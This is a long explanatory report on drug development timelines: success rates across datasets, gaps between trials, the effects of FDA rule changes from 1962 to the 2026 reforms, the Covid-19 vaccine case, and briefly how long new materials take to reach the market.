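Companies also lose time between trials. The IQVIA Institute estimated in 2024 that this "white space" takes up 45 per cent of a drug's development time, ranging from 13 per cent for rare cancers to 59 per cent for infectious and cardiovascular diseases. Roland reports that the following year's edition put it at only 17 months, down from 32 in 2022.

Different definitions of white space probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The 2024 estimate takes the time from the start of one phase to the start of the next and subtracts the length of the trial, which is counted as over once researchers have collected the data for the main outcome. Any further follow-up and analysis therefore count as white space, even though staff may be busy throughout. Informa Connect describes the 17 months as running from the end of one study to the start of the next.

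White space can be consistent with the overlapping phases in Sertkaya and Berger, because a phase can contain several trials, some of which continue after the company has learnt enough to plan the next phase. For example, the most important Phase II trial may finish a year before Phase III begins, while a smaller Phase II trial is still running when Phase III starts. There is then a year of white space after the most important trial, even though the phases overlap when measured as a whole.

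*Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021), by Ken Getz of Tufts University, describes a study of drugs approved from 2008 to 2018 without an expedited review. In the study, 82 per cent of programmes had a gap, averaging 17 months, between the end of Phase II and the start of the pivotal Phase III trials. Roland's figure is also 17 months, but it covers all the gaps in a programme. The average gap between Phase II and Phase III rose from 12 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months for those approved in 2014–2018.

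Executives interviewed by the Tufts team blamed delays on slow internal decisions, poor use of Phase II data, failure to prepare supplies and long exchanges with regulators. One company estimated that it spent four to five months on those exchanges, so regulators cause some waiting that does not appear in review time. Another executive explained that companies want to use the commercial version of a drug in their large trials, and that producing it at scale can take months or years.

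Some of this time is avoidable. Smith and colleagues report that the drug maker Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5 after reorganising its development work, partly by shortening the transitions between stages. IQVIA sells services that promise such savings, so it has an interest in presenting the gaps as waste.

### Survivors and hidden causes

All these datasets trace development backwards from approved drugs, so they omit time spent on earlier candidates that failed. Suppose a team spends five years testing a compound that fails in Phase II, then takes eight years to get a second compound from its first trial to approval. The records will show eight years, although patients waited at least thirteen years from the first compound's first trial. Only about one in eight candidates that enter Phase I is approved, so many approved drugs have failed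 predecessors like this.

The records are also out of date by the time anyone can compile them. A drug approved in 2024, ten years after its first trial began, was developed largely under the trial methods and rules of the 2010s.

Even for approved drugs, dates alone do not show why a stage was slow. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years for medicines in the EU, with a range from eight months for two Covid-19 vaccines to 223 months (nearly nineteen years) for the antibiotic oritavancin. Oritavancin's clinical development began in 1996. Its developers changed the manufacturing process several times, and in 2008 a previous owner applied for approval and then withdrew the application. A dataset with only the first and last dates would include none of these events.

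Recruitment time is easier to measure. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. But this figure does not show whether enrolment took so long because the disease was rare, the company recruited at too few hospitals, or a regulator required a large trial.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of drugs. In the cancer study, drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for the others. Reviews took about six months for both groups. The faster drugs may have had larger effects, which would have allowed smaller trials. Regulators may also have accepted surrogate endpoints for them more often, or the companies may have known more about the disease before they started.

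## How failed trials multiply the time and effort behind each approved drug

Companies test many more drugs in people than they ever sell. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. Chancellor works for Citeline, which sells data on drug development. Of the programmes that entered Phase I, 47.3 per cent moved on to Phase II. The success rates were 28.0 per cent for Phase II, 55.0 per cent for Phase III and 91.8 per cent for the regulator's review. Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7 per cent likelihood of approval for a programme entering Phase I, or about one in 15.

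Regulators turn down few of the drugs they review, but they also influence which drugs companies submit. A company with weak Phase III results often drops the drug without applying for approval, partly because it expects a refusal. Phase II has the lowest success rate, probably because it is usually the first stage at which researchers can see whether a drug helps patients.

### Why published success rates differ

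Chancellor's success rate is about half the one in eight that the US health department's figures imply, and some published rates exceed 20 per cent. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one of them. The success rate is 20 per cent if researchers count each disease as a separate programme, but 100 per cent if they count drugs.

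*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,092 drugs in trials at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, and 274 first approvals. The companies' success rates averaged 14.3 per cent and ranged from 8.1 per cent at AbbVie to 22.8 per cent at Amgen. The paper also cites a report for BIO, the US biotechnology trade group. That report counted programmes, rather than drugs, at 1,779 companies from 2011 to 2020 and found a success rate of 7.9 per cent. It used the same database as Chancellor and many of the same years, so neither independently confirms the other.

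The choice of companies also affects the measured success rate. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that large companies obtained 65 per cent of their new drugs from outside, mainly from biotech firms. When a large company buys a drug that has already passed Phase II, it gains a candidate with good prospects, while the biotech firms' failures are not counted in its record. This mild survivor bias raises the rate. However, including drugs that entered Phase I in 2021 makes the rate too low, because they had almost no chance of approval by 2022.

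Researchers also have to deal with missing records. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced about 41,000 programmes between 2000 and 2015. Some drugs appeared in Phase III with no record of Phase II, and the researchers assumed that these had passed it. Suppose a database has 100 drugs in Phase II, of which 30 go on to Phase III, and another 20 that appear only in Phase III. The usual method gives a Phase II success rate of 30 per cent (30 out of 100), while theirs gives 42 per cent (50 out of 120). On the same data, their method gave a likelihood of approval of 13.8 per cent and the usual method gave 6.9 per cent. (The phase rates they print beside the lower figure multiply to 8.7 per cent, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.)

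Unfinished programmes also make success rates hard to estimate. Wong and colleagues treated a programme as abandoned if it had not advanced within 360 days of the end of Phase I, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. But 540 days, or about 18 months, is shorter than the average gap of 21.6 months after Phase II in the Tufts study's later approvals, so they probably counted some continuing programmes as failures. Their overall success rate also leaves out programmes still in progress, including those that had already passed Phase I or II. Because failures generally end sooner than successes, this exclusion lowers the rate. Multiplying their separate phase rates of 66.4, 58.3 and 59.0 per cent gives about 23 per cent.

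An average approval rate depends on the mix of diseases it covers. Cancer made up about 42 per cent of the programmes in Wong and colleagues' data, and only 3.4 per cent of cancer programmes led to approval, compared with 20.9 per cent of the rest.

The IQVIA Institute calculates a combined success rate from all the trial phases that ended in a single year. Like life expectancy, the figure is hypothetical, because it assumes that a drug faces that year's success rates throughout its development. The institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* put it at 10.8 per cent for 2023, the highest since 2018. Phase III success rose again in 2024, according to the institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports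 that industry-wide success rates then stayed the same, although small companies using AI did better in Phase I.

| Source | Years | What one case is | Likelihood of approval | Phase I entries per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | One drug for one disease | 6.7% | 15 |
| BIO report | 2011–2020 | One drug for one disease | 7.9% | 13 |
| IQVIA Institute | 2023 | Phase results from one year, combined | 10.8% | 9 |
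| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | One drug for one disease, with missing phases filled in | 13.8% | 7 |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | One drug at a large company | 14.3% | 7 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | One drug for its lead disease | 21.6% | 5 |

Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives a much higher average of 42 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 2024. The table excludes this figure because it is the share of individual trials with positive results, and only in diseases with at least 25 such trials.

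The rates for programmes are generally more useful to people waiting for a treatment for a particular disease, since a drug's approval for some other disease may not help them. The rates for drugs measure how often a new molecule becomes a medicine at all.

### Programme-years per approval

The number of programmes that must enter a stage for each approval is one divided by the chance of approval from that stage. The calculation below uses Chancellor's success rates and illustrative durations that add up to eight years, close to the median for approved drugs. A *programme-year* is one year of work on one programme.

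| Stage | Entries per approval | Years per programme | Programme-years per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 15.0 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| Phase II | 7.1 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| Phase III | 2.0 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Review | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Total | | 8 | 47.1 |

Companies therefore spend about 47 programme-years for each approval, eight of them on the successful drug. The calculation assumes that a failed programme spends as long in its last phase as a successful one spends in the same phase. Some failed programmes end early because the drug causes obvious harm, while others run longer because nobody wants to stop them.

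A year of Phase III costs far more than a year of Phase I, so programme-years don't show how much failure adds to cost. Patient numbers give a rough idea. With one trial per phase at the average sizes given earlier (51, 235 and 630 patients), a successful drug needs 916 patients. Including the failures, each approval needs about 3,700. Failure multiplies the time by about six but the patients by only about four, because most programmes stop before the large trials.

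If regulators made the same decisions instantly, companies would save 1.1 of the 47 programme-years. Doubling the Phase II success rate from 28 to 56 per cent would save 20 programme-years.

Companies can also save time by stopping bad drugs sooner. If the success rates for Phases I and II were swapped, the likelihood of approval would still be 6.7 per cent, but each approval would take about 40 programme-years instead of 47. Companies have moved in this direction. Chancellor reports that success in Phase I fell from over 75 per cent in 2006–2008 to below 40 per cent in 2021–2023, and thinks this is partly because companies now enrol more patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit. Earlier stopping should have left better drugs for the later phases, yet success rates fell there too. *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, published by Citeline's parent company,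 Norstella, acknowledges that early stopping does not fully explain the fall in Phase I.

### One after another, or all at once

A team that tried candidates one after another would need about 47 years on average to get an approval. It would typically have about 14 failures of 2.8 years each before a success that took eight years. The total time would depend heavily on luck. One team in 15 would succeed with its first candidate, and about half would succeed within ten attempts, or roughly 33 years.

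Now suppose that ten teams each start one candidate on the same day. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50

The wait for that success is only eight years. With 34 candidates, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Each approval still takes an average of 47 programme-years, but the teams work in parallel.

Drug companies test many candidates in parallel, so new drugs arrive every year despite the failures. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025. Failures delay treatment for a single disease most when few teams are working on it, or when a new attempt has to wait for lessons from the last one.

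### Candidates that fail together

Drugs for the same disease often depend on the same assumption, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In Alzheimer's disease, plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid beta build up in the brain. Many companies assumed that reducing amyloid would slow patients' decline, and several developed drugs to block BACE, an enzyme the body uses to make the fragment. Between 2017 and 2019, Merck, Johnson & Johnson, and three partnerships (AstraZeneca with Eli Lilly, Novartis with Amgen, and Biogen with Eisai) stopped large trials of these drugs. The drugs reduced amyloid, but none of the companies showed that patients benefited, and in several trials patients' memory or thinking got worse.

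Suppose a target has a one in five chance of being the right one, and a drug aimed at the right target has a one in three chance of approval. Drugs aimed at the wrong target always fail, so each drug has a 6.7 per cent chance of approval, as before. Ten drugs aimed at ten unrelated targets still have a 50 per cent chance of at least one approval. If all ten are aimed at the same target, the chance is about 20 per cent, and it would be about the same with a hundred drugs.

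In this model, a team that sees five drugs fail should lower its estimate that the target is right from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Companies can therefore gain useful evidence by waiting for a rival's result before starting their own trial. But they can also infer too much from failures. Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, cleared amyloid plaques and modestly slowed patients' decline, and the FDA gave them full approval in 2023 and 2024. A company that had abandoned every approach to amyloid in 2019 would have missed them. Chancellor lists Alzheimer's among the diseases where poor success rates have held back investment, which means fewer attempts and a longer wait for treatments.

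### Why candidates fail

Most drugs fail in trials because they do too little good or too much harm. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 36 sets of reported reasons from studies of drugs tested between 1963 and 2016. On average, biological reasons accounted for about 77 per cent of failures. These were mainly poor efficacy and safety problems, but also included poor absorption and other problems with how the body handled the drug. The remaining 23.5 per cent were commercial, strategic, undisclosed or "other" reasons. (The two figures exceed 100 per cent slightly, probably because some drugs failed for more than one reason.)

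*Six decades of evidence*, a later letter by Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026), cites a study with a finer breakdown of late-stage failures. In that study, 57 per cent were due to lack of efficacy, 17 per cent to safety and 22 per cent to commercial reasons.

A drug dropped for commercial reasons might have worked. Norstella explains that companies often drop a drug that will be neither the first nor the best of its kind, because it may not earn back its cost. Such decisions lower the likelihood of approval, but they don't show that the drug was unsafe or ineffective, or that a regulator would have refused it.

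A trial can find no benefit because the drug acted on the wrong target, or because researchers chose the wrong dose, enrolled patients too late in the disease or measured an outcome poorly suited to detecting a benefit. The usual records of failed trials classify all of these as efficacy failures.

Removing one cause of failure does not necessarily raise the overall success rate. According to a study cited by Filipova and colleagues, the share of failures due to poor absorption and similar problems fell from about 40 per cent in 1991 to below 10 per cent in 2000. Yet the average failure rate in the data they collected rose from 79.5 per cent in the 1980s to 88.1 per cent in the 1990s and 90.7 per cent in the 2000s. Some drugs that would once have failed because of poor absorption may have gone on to fail for another reason. The early figures come from small surveys, often of fewer than 100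 drugs, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016) argue in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the quality of early tests matters much more for overcoming these failures than the number of compounds tested. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. But the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

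Suppose one compound in 1,000 would win approval if a company developed it fully. A laboratory test that passes 80 per cent of the good compounds and 10 per cent of the bad ones improves the odds eightfold, to about 1 in 125 among those that pass. Testing ten times as many compounds would yield ten times as many of both kinds, so those odds would stay the same. Raising the pass mark would remove more of the bad compounds, but only to the extent that test scores predict what happens in people.

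Scannell and Bosley call this *predictive validity*. They measure it by the correlation, ρ, between candidates' results in an early test and their results on a later, more definitive measure, such as success in patients. Predictive validity differs from reliability, because testing a drug on more mice makes the result more repeatable but does not make mice more like people.

In their basic model, both results follow normal distributions. If a laboratory tests n candidates and picks the one with the highest score, the expected quality of its choice, in standard deviations above the average, is

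ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates should lie 1.62 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.4, the best-scoring of 10,000 should reach only 1.54. A small loss of validity has cancelled a tenfold increase in candidates. Scannell and Bosley find that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number that a laboratory tests.

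They also suggest that validity may have declined because a good test for a disease tends to produce good drugs, which leave companies with less reason to work on that disease. High blood pressure is a plausible example, since doctors already have cheap and effective drugs for it. Researchers then concentrate on diseases that still lack a good test, such as Alzheimer's.

This history is hard to check. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that researchers never directly measure most of the correlations in their model, because they seldom give people drugs that failed in the laboratory. Much of the decline in success rates could also have other causes. Chancellor points out that new drugs have to improve on a growing number of existing ones, and that companies may have accepted riskier projects. A company could raise its success rate by copying proven drugs, without improving any test.

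People also disagree about which tests to improve. Filipova and colleagues want companies to adopt more methods based on human cells and computer models, and several of them work for groups that campaign against animal experiments or for firms that develop alternatives. In a letter to the journal, Groenen objected that a drug's failure on a biological measure does not show that animal tests caused the failure. He also argued that tests on human cells leave researchers just as unsure which target matters in a disease. In their reply, Filipova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well animal tests predict results in people, and they cite an industry study in which animal tests picked up 48 per cent of the harms later seen in humans. When the animals showed no harm, people also showed none in 86 per cent of cases. These figures do not cover efficacy.

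Some companies have raised their success rates by choosing drugs and patients more carefully. AstraZeneca's success rate from candidate selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer's Phase II success rate rose from 19 to 53 per cent when it used biological markers to assess drugs. Both examples fit Scannell and Bosley's argument, but they are before-and-after comparisons at companies that changed several things at once. AstraZeneca changed how it chose targets, modelled doses, selected patients and assessed safety, so its results do not show which change helped most.

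## What happened to drug development when approval rules changed

Researchers can compare drug development before and after a change in the law, or between a country that made the change and one that did not. These comparisons help separate the delay caused by regulation from the delay caused by testing that companies would have done anyway.

### The 1962 requirement to prove efficacy

Before 1962, companies had to convince the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it in the United States, but they did not have to prove that it worked. The FDA did consider effectiveness when it judged safety, according to *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*. The agency had at most 180 days to object. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to prove efficacy, abolished the time limit and gave the FDA control over human trials. Congress passed them after the sedative thalidomide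 caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the new chemical entities that companies introduced each year, meaning drugs with a single active compound that nobody had sold before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he used the equation

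n = a + bX + cP − kN

where n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures prescriptions sold about two years earlier, P measures spending on doctors at that time, and N is the number of drugs companies had already introduced. A growing market encourages new drugs, while a large existing stock discourages them. He fitted the equation to the years 1948–62 and used it to predict the years after the law. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

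This is a lot to conclude from 15 annual observations. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, so they could drop sharply for other reasons. Peltzman's equation explains that earlier fall by changes in the market, but it has no term for how hard new drugs were to find, or for the caution that thalidomide probably caused among doctors and companies. If either reduced the number of new drugs after 1962, the equation's estimate of the law's effect would include that reduction.

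A comparison with Britain partly answers this objection, since British companies were working with the same science. Peltzman reports that the US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of more than half. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the US between 1962 and 1971. Critics called this the "drug lag". A later study, *The drug lag*, found that new drugs still reached the US an average of 1.9 years after Britain in 1983–87. The gap was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs but only 0.8 years for drugs against infections.

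Britain regulated drugs too, with voluntary safety reviews from 1964 and compulsory licensing from 1971, so the comparison is between stricter and looser rules. Companies may also launch a drug in one country first for commercial reasons. And a count of drugs gives a minor variant of an existing sedative the same weight as the first effective treatment for a disease.

Development also became much slower. Peltzman cites an estimate that drugs before 1962 took about two years on average to go from first clinical tests to approval. By the mid-1970s, development took "the better part of a decade", according to a review from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation. The law probably caused much of this increase, but companies were also developing more drugs for long-term use, which need longer trials whatever the rules.

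Peltzman also estimated that the benefits people lost from the missing good drugs greatly exceeded the money they saved on useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. He inferred the value of drugs mainly from how much of them people bought, and he left safety to a longer study. His method works only if doctors learn fairly quickly which drugs are effective, and the FDA's review of older drugs suggests that they often did not. After 1962 the agency reviewed about 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone, and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for over twenty years.

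### User fees and faster reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. Congress did not change the standard of proof, so the law is a fairly clean test of what happens when only review time changes.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Review times had already begun to fall before the fees, so the law cannot account for the whole 13-month drop. Even the full 13 months is small compared with the eight years that drugs now typically spend between their first human trial and approval.

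Critics worried that hurried reviewers would miss dangers. The same auditors found that companies withdrew about 3.5 per cent of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years after the law, compared with 3.1 per cent in the eight years before. The number of drugs withdrawn was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, but the FDA disputed their data.

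By the 2000s the FDA usually approved new drugs before European regulators did, so the drug lag had largely disappeared even though the FDA still required proof of efficacy. This suggests that slow reviews caused a good part of the original lag, although European countries had also adopted stricter requirements by then.

### Accelerated approval

In 1992 the FDA also introduced *accelerated approval*, partly in response to campaigns by people with AIDS. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if it agrees to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to show whether the early decision was right.

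FDA staff reviewed the first 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. When a confirmatory trial verified a drug's benefit, it was a median of 3.4 years after approval, which roughly measures how much sooner patients got an effective drug.

A 2024 study in *JAMA* examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate in the confirmatory trial. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were unresolved. These results probably understate the benefits somewhat, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which makes its effect on survival harder to detect.

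Early approval can also make the confirmatory trial harder to run. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. American women then had little reason to risk receiving a placebo, and the organisers recruited most of their 1,700 participants abroad. The trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

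The agency may now be growing more cautious about surrogates. In its June 2026 draft guidance, it favors trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could signal a wider change in the agency's thinking on accelerated approval.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The fastest modern example is the Covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer developed with the German company BioNTech. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use eleven months later, on 11 December.

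Most of the discovery work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before 2020, so measuring their development time from that year leaves it out. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and already knew which viral protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Others had spent decades learning to deliver messenger RNA, which carries the instructions cells use to make the protein.

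Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases of human trials in one plan. They tested several candidates in small groups starting in the spring, chose the one with milder side effects in July, and began the main trial on 27 July. While that trial was still enrolling, they examined safety data from its first few hundred participants. European regulators began reading laboratory data in October, before the trial had results.

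Manufacturing also overlapped with testing. Pfizer made doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and the US government promised in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised it. Governments paid several other companies to build capacity and make doses in advance. Some of this money bought nothing useful. The German company CureVac, for example, withdrew its first vaccine after a trial showed it was only about 48 per cent effective.

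The main trial enrolled about 43,500 people and gave half of them a placebo. The organisers planned to wait for 164 cases of Covid-19, which would give them a 90 per cent chance of showing that the vaccine was more than 30 per cent effective if its true efficacy was 60 per cent. The main analysis included 170 cases, 8 among the vaccinated and 162 among those on the placebo. Researchers had observed the two groups for 2,214 and 2,222 person-years respectively, so the efficacy was

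1 − (8/2,214)/(162/2,222) ≈ 0.95

The virus was spreading so widely that people in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7.3 per cent a year. The analysis covered an average of only 44 days per participant. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have had to follow the same number of people for about fifteen months each to record as many cases.

The companies still tested the vaccine in animals and randomly assigned participants to receive it or a placebo. The FDA required a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, because most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. The agency reviewed the application in three weeks and held a public meeting of outside experts. It granted full approval in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

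The trial was too small to reveal every harm. If none of about 22,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, researchers can use the rule of three to rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 7,000. In 2021, doctors discovered that the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation. Even a flawless trial of this size could easily have missed it, because the rate was around 1 in 10,000 among young men, the group most often affected.

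A company developing a drug for a slow disease could copy only part of this. If the drug would normally take eight years, removing all 17 months of idle time between trials and cutting a ten-month review to one month would still leave nearly six years. Running the phases together could save more time but would expose more patients to doses and drugs that later fail. Some of the remaining time is fixed. The main trial of lecanemab, the Alzheimer's antibody, followed each patient for 18 months because the disease advances slowly and the drug's effect is modest. Urgency and money may not be enough even for an infection. Companies and governments have spent decades on HIV vaccines, and no large trial has produced one good enough to license.

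### The FDA's reforms of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced a new kind of priority voucher meant to cut review from 10–12 months to one or two. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug qualifies by serving a national priority, such as meeting a large unmet need or moving production to the US, and the standards for approval stay the same. Companies submit parts of the application early, but the FDA counts review time only from the final submission, so some of the saving comes from work done before then. Eglovitch (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported questions about whether the agency's claims of speed were valid.

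The FDA's page listed nine approvals by 17 July 2026, including a higher dose of the existing drug semaglutide. The first approval of a new molecular entity came only in April 2026. Critics also object to how the agency chose the drugs. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, pointed out that 10 of the 22 chosen drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

The programme may already be over. BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a Reuters report, based on six anonymous sources, that the FDA still accepts voucher applications but no longer acts on them. By then the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, but it had awarded no vouchers since Marty Makary left as commissioner in May. A spokesperson told BioSpace that work under the programme was "ongoing".

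The move from two pivotal trials to one is also less settled than the FDA's February 2026 announcement implied. The agency's June draft is nonbinding and can still change. It would let a company rely on a single trial if strong outside evidence supports it, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise, the trial itself must be highly persuasive, and early-phase data can provide the support. Arnold & Porter calls the single trial the draft's new default, although other lawyers read it more cautiously. According to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*, the acting commissioner retreated in July from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journals, where the one-trial policy also first appeared.

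The one-trial policy may not change practice much. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66 per cent of the new drugs the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 already relied on one trial. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted there, expects the FDA to keep asking for two trials of drugs for common diseases. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so dropping one saves money even when the two would have run at the same time.

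The risk depends on how many of the drugs entering pivotal trials work. If half of them do, and a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of the drugs that pass one trial will be useless. If only one in ten works, the share rises to 20 per cent, and requiring a second trial would cut it to less than 1 per cent. The draft guidance reflects this reasoning. It states that the usual statistical threshold may not be strict enough for a single trial of a drug that is unlikely to work, and allows a less strict one where other evidence is strong.

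On 22 June 2026 the US health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to bring more clinical research to the US. The FDA says in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies often submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that submitting only what is needed could save 6 to 12 months. It also proposes a pilot in which companies would prepare their applications with research institutions and submit them in parts. The agency was still asking for comments on the pilot in July, so any savings are forecasts. In April 2025 the FDA had announced that it planned to phase out many of the animal tests it required for antibody drugs. Arnold & Porter notes that TrialBlazer would also spare some other companies unnecessary animal studies.

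Officials justify these changes partly by comparison with China and Australia, where companies often expect to start trials faster, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). But HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* acknowledges that the FDA's 30-day wait before a first human trial is comparable to the waits in both countries. The larger delay comes earlier, since companies that request a meeting with the FDA before applying take an average of 380 days from that request to submit the application. This includes time spent on their own animal tests and manufacturing, so the FDA does not cause all of the delay. Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals can add more time. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator, which does not review the data itself. Even if a US company saved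 a year this way, it would still have to complete the later trial phases.

### What the delay buys

Testing sometimes stops a drug that would have killed people. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 per cent, and many doctors expected it to prevent heart attacks. Pfizer tested it in about 15,000 patients and stopped the trial in 2006, when 93 of those taking it had died compared with 59 of the others. At that rate, torcetrapib might have killed about 3,000 people a year for every million who took it, and doctors would have had trouble noticing because deaths are common among heart patients anyway.

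More often, testing stops drugs that simply don't work. In 2017 the FDA published 22 examples of drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising results in Phase II but disappointing results in Phase III. In 14 of them, the only problem was a lack of efficacy.

Slow approval also causes deaths, although the people who die for lack of a drug are harder to identify. Econlib cites an estimate by Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because nitrazepam reached the US five years after Britain. The estimate depends on the assumptions that Americans would have switched to nitrazepam and that it would have prevented those deaths. The benefit of speed is much easier to see with Covid-19. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

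A simple calculation shows why people disagree about how to balance the harm from delay against the harm from unsafe drugs. Suppose a drug that 100,000 people would take enters a three-year Phase III trial with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it works, it saves 10 lives a year per 1,000 patients, so waiting for the trial would lose an expected 1,650 lives. Selling the drug immediately would do more harm than good during those three years only if a failed drug killed more than about 12 patients per 1,000 each year, four times as many as torcetrapib did.

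The calculation assumes, however, that the trial still takes place and that doctors abandon the drug if it fails. If selling the drug early prevents the trial, patients may keep taking a useless or harmful drug for decades, as they did with many products approved before 1962. Companies would also have less reason to look for a better one.

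## How long new materials take, from surveys and case histories

Researchers can follow thousands of drugs from their first human trial to approval, but nobody keeps similar records for materials. No single agency approves new materials, and a company that develops one does not have to disclose when it started. The common claim that a material takes ten to twenty years therefore rests on a few examples, most of them chosen to illustrate the delay.

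### Where the figure comes from

King (2018), in *Faster*, traces the 20-year figure to Thomas Eagar, a metallurgist at MIT. Eagar's 1995 magazine article, *Bringing New Materials to Market*, gave nine examples of materials that took 20 years to go from discovery to commercial use, the earliest from the mid-nineteenth century. In a later lecture, he described the 20 years as the time from discovery to large-scale production. He thought the long wait was one reason venture capitalists avoid materials companies. An investor who wants 8 per cent a year, which Eagar considered typical, needs about $4.70 back after 20 years for each dollar invested.

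Nine cases spread over more than a century cannot show what is typical, especially if Eagar chose them because they took 20 years. King thinks a survey of everything developed in laboratories would find many materials that took longer or never sold, and more than a few that took less time.

Other sources give similar figures but add few cases. *Setting the Scene*, the National Academies' 2001 summary of talks at a US forum, puts the time from invention to widespread adoption at 15 to 20 years for a material and 2 to 5 years for a consumer product. But it says that new materials for jet engines typically take at least five years. That five-year figure probably starts when an engine maker already has a promising alloy.

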